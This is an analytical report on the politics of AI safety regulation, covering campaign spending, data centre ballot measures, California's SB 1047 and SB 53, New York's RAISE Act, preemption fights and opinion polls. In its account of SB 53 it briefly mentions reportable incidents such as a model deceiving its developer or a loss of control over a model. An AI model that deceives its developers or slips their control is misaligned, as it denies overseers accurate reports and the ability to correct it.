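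With $37.6 million for Leading the Future, the safety side's lead falls from $16.5 million to about $7 million. The lead is even smaller under White's total of $79 million, which leaves only about $41 million for everyone else, possibly including smaller industry groups. The safety side therefore roughly matched the industry's campaign spending and may have exceeded it, but a lead as large as the one in Transformer's figures is doubtful.

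White's and Transformer's totals predate the post-election reports that the committees had to file by 3 December. Those reports are more likely to add information about donors and remaining cash than to change the spending totals, because super PACs must report most late advertising within a day.

Near-equality in spending is still surprising, because the theory predicts that the diffuse side will have almost nothing. Patrons explain much of it. The safety side's known donors include AI researchers, executives and unions, and nothing suggests that its money came from small donations by millions of people at risk from AI. The industry also chose to spend less than it could. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. If it had spent that too, industry would have been ahead even by Transformer's count, with about $48 million against $44.4 million.

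### Spending that never had to happen

Leading the Future's unspent money may still influence Congress, as Chamon and Kaplan's iceberg theory would suggest. If a candidate decided in January not to mention AI regulation, for fear of being targeted as Bores was, the network may have got what it wanted from that candidate without spending anything.

Nobody has measured how often this happened. A researcher could compare what candidates said about AI before and after the attacks on Bores, looking for a greater change in districts where Leading the Future might have spent money. Some candidates were clearly not silenced. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. But those are popular targets, and a candidate could attack data centres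 while saying nothing about testing frontier models.

The results probably weakened the threat. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers now have less to fear. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won. Politicians who took his 2024 defeat as a warning have now seen that a candidate the industry opposed can return two years later.

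Money can restore some of that fear. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency groups' funds at roughly $260 million, which would leave them up to $90 million for later elections. Leading the Future says it is committed to several elections and that 2028 "will show who actually cares". Its donors Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could easily replace its losses by giving another $75 million, without persuading anyone else to contribute, whereas Guardrails Alliance has to keep tech workers and unions interested for two more years.

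### Data centres on the ballot

The industry's clearest defeat came in local ballot measures on data centres. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban on data centres to the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, approved limits on large operators that seek tax breaks.

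These votes are evidence that residents can beat a rich industry, but they concern local harms rather than catastrophic risk. People who live near a proposed data centre can see the site and expect noise, demand for water and new power lines, while most of the benefits go to customers and shareholders elsewhere. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Someone can vote against a data centre for these reasons without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

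As with the petition in Pennsylvania, Olson's theory predicts that the residents of one town will organise far more easily than those of a whole country. A few hundred signatures may be enough to put a question on the ballot. In Wilson's terms, both sides have concentrated interests.

A ballot measure also removes most of the stages at which lobbyists can weaken a proposal. Voters approve or reject the text themselves, so the industry can't ask a committee chair to delay it. The United States has no national referendums, so a federal safety law would have to pass both houses of Congress and then get through agency rulemaking. Some states let voters pass laws directly, and a state measure on frontier AI would be a closer test of whether the public will vote for protection from a risk it can't see.

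The 41 places weren't a random sample of the country either. A measure reaches the ballot where somebody cares enough to put it there, so the count omits towns where residents welcomed a data centre or never heard of a proposal. The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, and a company turned away by one can try another. The bans may raise the cost of building and make investors nervous, but moving a data centre to another county would not make the models trained there any safer.

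## What happened to AI safety bills

A bill on frontier AI can change at every stage, unlike a ballot measure. California and New York have both enacted such bills, but only after removing their strongest parts. Congress has enacted none, and it has refused requests from much of the industry to stop the states from legislating.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut the model down. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm",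 such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from unions and many technology companies, and opposition from a coalition of industry associations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported it.

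Wiener softened the bill before the final votes. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, an early draft would have widened the crime of perjury and created a state Frontier Model Division. The final text dropped the perjury clause, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that a Board of Frontier Models replaced the division. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes, and afterwards told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

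California's legislature passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, and Newsom vetoed it that September (Michigan Public, 2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objections were that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, that it applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Newsom's message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

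### What survived in SB 53

Newsom then asked a working group to propose better rules. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 in print and whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group's final report recommended outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the law that followed does not require them. The recommendation is some evidence against industry capture of the group, which Li's role might lead readers to suspect.

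Wiener's second bill, SB 53, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They removed audits that were to begin in 2030, a date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier committee analysis. They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the protection for contractors who report dangers and the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.

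Unions, safety groups and Anthropic supported SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, and three other business associations said they would oppose it unless legislators changed it further. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
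|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
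| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability | Attorney general can sue for damages, including punitive damages | Fines only |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have caused harm |
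| Oversight | New nine-member board | Existing state offices |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

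The change to incident reports could matter more than the fines. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer is the one kind of incident they must report even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

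Two of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. It too leaves out smaller models, and its requirements don't depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The biggest change was that SB 53 required less of companies. Newsom could also cite the working group's report as supporting evidence, which SB 1047 had lacked.

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists Micah Lasher, who later beat Bores in the congressional primary, among the co-sponsors. Legislators removed outside audits and whistleblower protection from the bill before the vote. Bores's office thought labour law already covered most of the protections in the whistleblower section.

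The rest of the bill passed in June by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill were in favour.

Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes how industry groups turned to Governor Kathy Hochul after they lost in the legislature. A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can offer to sign it in return for "chapter amendments", which the legislature passes afterwards. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that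 the trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, in a letter that The Tech Oversight Project (2025) publicised.

In December Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with California's. Lapowsky (2025), in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes one anonymous source whose "gut reaction" was that Leading the Future, then starting its campaign against Bores, had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

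Hochul had raised money from both sides. Bores helped raise about $250,000 for her re-election, and Ron Conway, an investor whom the Public Press calls a principal backer of Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco. The American Prospect reports a suspicion that Hochul delayed the decision so that she could collect from both camps.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after the sponsors agreed to a compromise, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

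| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE after amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with over 10^26 operations |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer reports its assessment of the risk |
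| Audits | None | None |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek fines and court orders; no private lawsuits | Attorney general can seek fines; no private lawsuits |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 72 hours, mostly for events that have caused harm |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
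| In force | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue threshold oddly exempts well-funded developers with little revenue from the heavier duties. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors and spends $300 million training a frontier model before it has any customers. The June version would have covered the start-up in full, but the final law imposes only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million, however dangerous the model is.

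The Public Press calls the final New York law nearly indistinguishable from California's in its effect, which goes a little too far. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists substantive additions, including a dedicated office, developer fees to fund it, and the 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking powers as broad, and MultiState notes that it may consider further reporting requirements. A future official could therefore restore some of what Hochul removed, but could also write lenient rules, since business tends to do well in rulemaking.

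By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in adopting laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the US House passed, by one vote, a large budget bill that contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups for the big technology companies supported the ban, while Dario Amodei opposed it in the New York Times. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians who wanted states to be able to protect their voices from imitation.

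Budget rules made it hard to include pure policy in the bill, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and on artists' likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

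The industry's allies tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Transformer reported in early December that this attempt had also failed. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that President Trump signed an executive order that month, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so the White House still needed Congress. In March 2026 it was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

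State laws can become an argument for federal preemption. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) reports that weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Software & Information Industry Association said Congress should now create a single national framework. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that a law meant to set the minimum for regulation was becoming the maximum.

### Europe's postponement

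The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Those for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. More than 100 civil society groups and unions opposed changes to the Act.

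The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Its official reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards were late, so companies would not know how to comply. The amendment took effect in July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and those for regulated products to August 2028, and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

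The postponement is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it first seems. The companies had also asked for a pause in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier AI, but the EU did not postpone them. Under these rules, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", a threshold one-tenth of California's. The delay mainly benefited companies that use AI in hiring, lending or manufacturing. In Wilson's terms, those companies have a concentrated interest, but a different one from that of the frontier developers.

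### Federal bills in late 2026

Congress considered many AI bills in 2026 but passed none on frontier safety. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate proposals, none with a date for a vote: a "kill switch" bill, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

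By December, members had put forward three more detailed plans, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Backers | Distinctive requirements | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
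| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations check models; developers need approval before release | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside companies; binding safety standards; developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm others | Discussion draft |

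The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months.

FRONTIER's history suggests that Republican support may depend on limiting state AI laws. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sponsored the July 2026 version with Trahan. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Any bill that Congress hasn't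 passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The executive branch has moved further than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California and New York had both dropped audit requirements from their bills the year before. A later president could withdraw the demand more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

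### Where the bills lost their force

Olson's theory predicts that AI safety bills will be delayed and weakened. California legislators first proposed a law in February 2024, and the first duties took effect in January 2026. New York's duties would have applied from March 2026, but the amendments moved them to 2027. In both states, most of the surviving clauses are ones that large developers could accept, such as the requirement to publish a safety plan. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers were already writing such plans voluntarily.

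Industry did badly in recorded votes and much better in private negotiation, as Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict. In New York, 177 legislators voted for the RAISE Act and 23 against it, and then the governor's office got most of the bill's strictest clauses removed. Outsiders can see which clauses disappeared from a bill, but often not who asked for the change. In California, Wiener did not answer the Public Press's request for documents about contacts with industry, and the legislature declined to release them under an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

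Olson's theory has more trouble explaining why any laws passed. It predicts that an unorganised public will lose, yet large majorities in two legislatures passed bills that the biggest trade groups opposed. Wilson's concept of the policy entrepreneur better describes Wiener, Bores and Gounardes, who each became nationally known for promoting the bills. The result looks like Peltzman's compromise between producers and voters, because the laws passed but cost the industry little.

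The ban's opponents were well organised, so the 99–1 vote was less of a public victory over the industry than it looks. Governors and attorneys general had their own powers to protect, and Tennessee's musicians had a senator on their side. Fewer senators cared about the issue than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed and the ban was sure to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. Weeks earlier, the ban had passed the House inside a bill of about 1,000 pages, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known it was there.

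Even so, the industry failed to get the ban it wanted. It has had no comparable defeat over a federal safety bill. This fits Denzau and Munger's model, which implies that the public is better at blocking favours than at getting rules passed.

### Other reasons for weak rules

Politicians may weaken AI laws for reasons that have little to do with which groups are organised. The explanations overlap, but they predict that different clauses will be removed and that different groups will object.

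Competition with China is the reason opponents of regulation give most often, but it poorly explains the New York amendments. Leading the Future's leaders said laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China" to win the race for AI leadership, and someone who believes this has grounds to oppose anything that slows American developers. But the June version covered models built by distillation, partly to reach the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Hochul's rewrite removed that clause. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the governor had "let China off the hook". The argument also failed to keep senators behind the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted for it, although many of the other 99 are hawkish on China.

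Fear of losing investment better explains the governors' decisions. Newsom opened the veto message by praising the state's AI companies. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in the 1970s that business has power over governments even when it doesn't lobby, because politicians depend on it for jobs and tax revenue. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, was asking for. Anxiety about the state's reputation among investors would explain that more easily than lobbying by Tech:NYC. The same fear would be weaker in the US Senate, since most states have no frontier developer to lose.

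A company could not escape these laws just by moving its headquarters. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so a developer could avoid it only by giving up its customers there. It could still move its offices and staff out of anger, or threaten to, and a governor who faces re-election may not want to take that risk.

Some politicians sincerely doubt that the risk is large, or that anyone yet knows which rules would reduce it. AEI argues that regulation should begin with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, early rules may turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. Such doubt is a good reason to drop a ban on releasing models, since officials might ban the wrong ones.

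Uncertainty about the danger is a much worse reason to drop audits and early incident reports, which would help officials learn how large the risk is. An unsure legislator should want to know when someone steals a model, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The strongest defence of the change is practical. In her signing memo, Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity", and a company might reasonably struggle to decide which odd behaviour counts as evidence of increased risk. That calls for a clearer definition, because a rule that applies only after an injury, though clearer, gives up most of the warning.

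Federalism helped to defeat the moratorium, because state officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers. It also encouraged states to copy one another, since a company that sells in every state would rather follow one set of rules. Hochul praised the final law for creating a "unified benchmark" with California. A wish for uniformity can explain why New York adopted California's definitions and forms, but it doesn't explain the smaller fines, because a company can fill in the same report whether the penalty for a false one is $1 million or $10 million.

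Splits among the companies helped SB 53 to pass. With Anthropic in favour, legislators could answer the claim that no frontier developer could operate under the rules. But Anthropic announced its support three days after the last big round of cuts to the bill, and the Public Press found that it had spent $200,000 lobbying on it. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic used that money to strengthen or weaken the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic also both welcomed New York's law after it was amended, while asking for a federal one. A divided industry may be easier to regulate, as Callander expects, but its members can still agree on a law that requires little of them.

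A company that supports regulation its industry opposes can face political attacks. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, was publicly attacking Anthropic as a left-wing opponent of the president, and Amodei published a statement stressing how much the company and the administration agreed on. Other developers could see that supporting regulation might lose them allies in Washington, which gave them a reason to leave the argument to their trade associations.

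## Opinion surveys and message experiments

Politicians in California and New York cut the strictest clauses from their AI bills. The risk this posed to them at the next election depends on how many voters wanted those clauses and how strongly. Someone can agree that AI needs more regulation, rank it below a dozen other issues, and never vote, give money or protest because of it. A poll that measures only agreement is therefore a poor guide to the political risk of weakening a bill.

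### What people agree with

In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 US adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share answering "too quickly" was 63 per cent in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, and 71 per cent in a May poll reported by YouGov (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), from September, reports a lower figure of half of voters.

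People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law, but in polls on regulation most also favour caution. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58 per cent of people answered that there was too little regulation rather than too much, and 21 per cent answered the opposite. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in mid-September on whether safety or innovation mattered more. Overall, 76 per cent chose safety and 12 per cent chose innovation; among Republicans, the split was 73 to 18. These two-sided questions are better evidence than asking people to agree with a statement, because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out.

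Question wording needs closer scrutiny when the pollster campaigns on the issue. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 81 per cent of voters in closely contested House districts supported "guardrails" and 8 per cent wanted no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI rules, and few people would say they were against guardrails.

At the federal level, the law trails opinion, as the pessimistic argument predicts. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* reports that in a December 2025 poll, supporters of more AI regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 percentage points. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

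But the polls do not show that the public wanted the particular clauses that California and New York dropped. A voter who puts safety ahead of innovation hasn't chosen between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline for incident reports, and has probably never heard of either. The closest thing to a specific demand is much more drastic. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. No state has come close to banning its development.

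Many of these opinions are also weak. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67 per cent disapproved, which left almost nobody without a view. *Trump and AI* asked likely voters a similar question about a week earlier and found 19 per cent approving, 52 per cent disapproving and 29 per cent not sure. Likely voters usually know more about politics than other adults, so the difference in unsure answers probably comes from how easily each poll let people say they had no opinion.

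Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Voters with this distrust may want regulation in principle but still give a politician little credit for setting up a regulator.

### Concern about human survival

Survey answers vary most on questions about extinction. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, cited by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a YouGov survey, 41 per cent were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race.

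The YouGov question covers every technology, including nuclear weapons, so read literally it should attract more concern than a question about AI alone. It got far less, probably because "will cause the end" is a much stronger claim than "could threaten". People can worry about a threat without expecting it to happen. Neither figure is the true level of public fear, and a campaigner who quotes one without the question is choosing how worried the public appears.

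The same problem applies to a survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. According to one second-hand account, the survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 per cent to 36 per cent in two years. That 31-point drop is about as large as the gap between the Quinnipiac and YouGov results, which seems to have come from a change in wording rather than opinion. These figures are evidence of a real fall only if the foundation asked comparable people the same question both times.

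Later American polls show no sign that people have stopped caring about control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people more readily call something important than say they worry about it, so this does not refute the Seismic figure either.

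### Where AI ranks

AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between it and other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an NBC News poll taken shortly before the midterms, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives a result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. The table compares these results with the NBC exit poll result that Gage reports.

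| Poll | What voters were answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | What are your top two issues? | 6% chose AI |
| NBC News, October 2026 | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% chose AI |

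The questions are paraphrased, but the contrast between 56 per cent and 1 per cent doesn't depend on their exact wording. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor. If 56 per cent of voters said this about each of ten issues, the average voter would have between five and six major factors. The lower figures come from questions that require a trade-off.

The 56 per cent figure may reflect views on data centres rather than AI models. Gage says the question covered AI and data centres, while Reason says it covered "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The networks have usually shared one exit poll, so this is probably the same finding. If the question was only about data centres, the result is evidence of how voters feel about electricity bills and land use,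 not about testing frontier models.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research ranked AI higher, finding it a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This could still be consistent with the other results, because an issue can outrank all three and remain far behind the cost of living.

Jain reports that 27 per cent of voters in the poll said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and that 25 per cent both said this and left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it. Of the remaining voters, about one in 18 put AI in their top two, or about 4 per cent of all voters. These rates are rough because the figures are rounded, but people who expected extinction were hardly more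 likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

Jain's title attributes this to not caring, but there are other possible reasons. "Likely" had no date attached, so someone may expect extinction in 300 years and worry about this month's rent. Some people may have used the question to express a general dislike of AI. Others may believe their answer but think voting can't change the outcome. A politician has little to fear from any of these groups, but only the last might be won over by a candidate with a convincing plan.

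### Whether it decided votes

Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The CBS exit poll supports this. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Voters who wanted to punish a party over AI would also have had trouble deciding which one. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Concern about AI can't move many votes between the parties when neither has a clear lead in trust on the issue.

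The pace of AI development may start to divide Democrats and Republicans. In YouGov's poll from late May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent, a gap of 22 points instead of five. Different pollsters and questions could explain the wider gap. But Trump had spoken against slowing AI down, and if Republican voters have begun to follow him, the issue could become more useful to Democrats at elections and laws on it could become harder to pass.

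Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, disagrees with the view that data centres mattered little. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, which seems to support that view, but Britschgi suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so nobody could stand out by opposing them. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, noticed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who belong to different parties, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. If politicians change position because they expect voters to care, voters have influenced them, even though exit polls will not measure it.

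Even 3 per cent of voters can decide a very close race. If 3 per cent of voters in a district vote solely on data centres, would otherwise have split evenly, and now prefer the stricter candidate by two to one, that candidate gains a margin of one percentage point.

AI may also have affected votes through other issues. Voters' main complaint about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the leading concern in the NBC poll. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) think AI touched on several issues that determined votes, including the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy. This is plausible, but politicians could address these concerns without passing any rules on catastrophic risk.

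### From opinion to action

A small personal cost can change opinions about AI more than a large shared danger. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. In Jain's poll, by contrast, expecting human extinction barely affected whether voters ranked AI as a priority. Support for a data centre and the priority given to AI are different measures, but the pattern is consistent with Olson's argument.

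Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers did not think their own would disappear. The following spring, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Even such a common expectation could produce few campaigners if most people think the losses will fall on others.

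PauseAI's London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people, while the Pennsylvania data centre petition drew more than 1,800 signatures, but marching takes more effort than signing. If one signer in ten would also have marched, that would be about 180 people, fewer than marched in London. If one in five would have, it would be about 360. Nobody knows the actual rate, so we can't tell from these figures which cause had more committed supporters.

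The petitioners had more reason to think they could win, which makes people more willing to act. The petition is also memorable because it succeeded. Hundreds of American groups were fighting data centres that spring, and a fair comparison would include the petitions that failed. The campaign group ControlAI offers some evidence for the opposite case. Its team of three talked about extinction and persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

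### Extinction against concrete harms

Experiments avoid most of these difficulties by giving comparable people different messages and the same opportunity to act. The largest on this question is a trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

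Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and also found extinction the weakest theme, in every demographic group. Jobs and children did best in their test. The two studies therefore disagree about which themes work best, and British readers' strong response to environmental harm may not hold elsewhere or for long.

An index score is hard to convert into a signing rate. If the scale stretches small differences, scores of 14 for extinction and 100 for environmental harm might correspond to signing rates of, say, 24 and 28 per cent, and the ranking would matter much less to a campaigner. The quarter of respondents who signed were also shown the petition at the end of a survey about the dangers of AI. Outside a study, people have to find the petition themselves, and most will not be looking for it.

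Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Participants were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and harms to other people, particularly people they felt responsible for. Concern for others matters to the theory because, in the worked example of a US safety bill, even slight concern for strangers could justify a donation. But messages about extinction seem a poor way to arouse that concern, even though extinction would harm more people than anything else.

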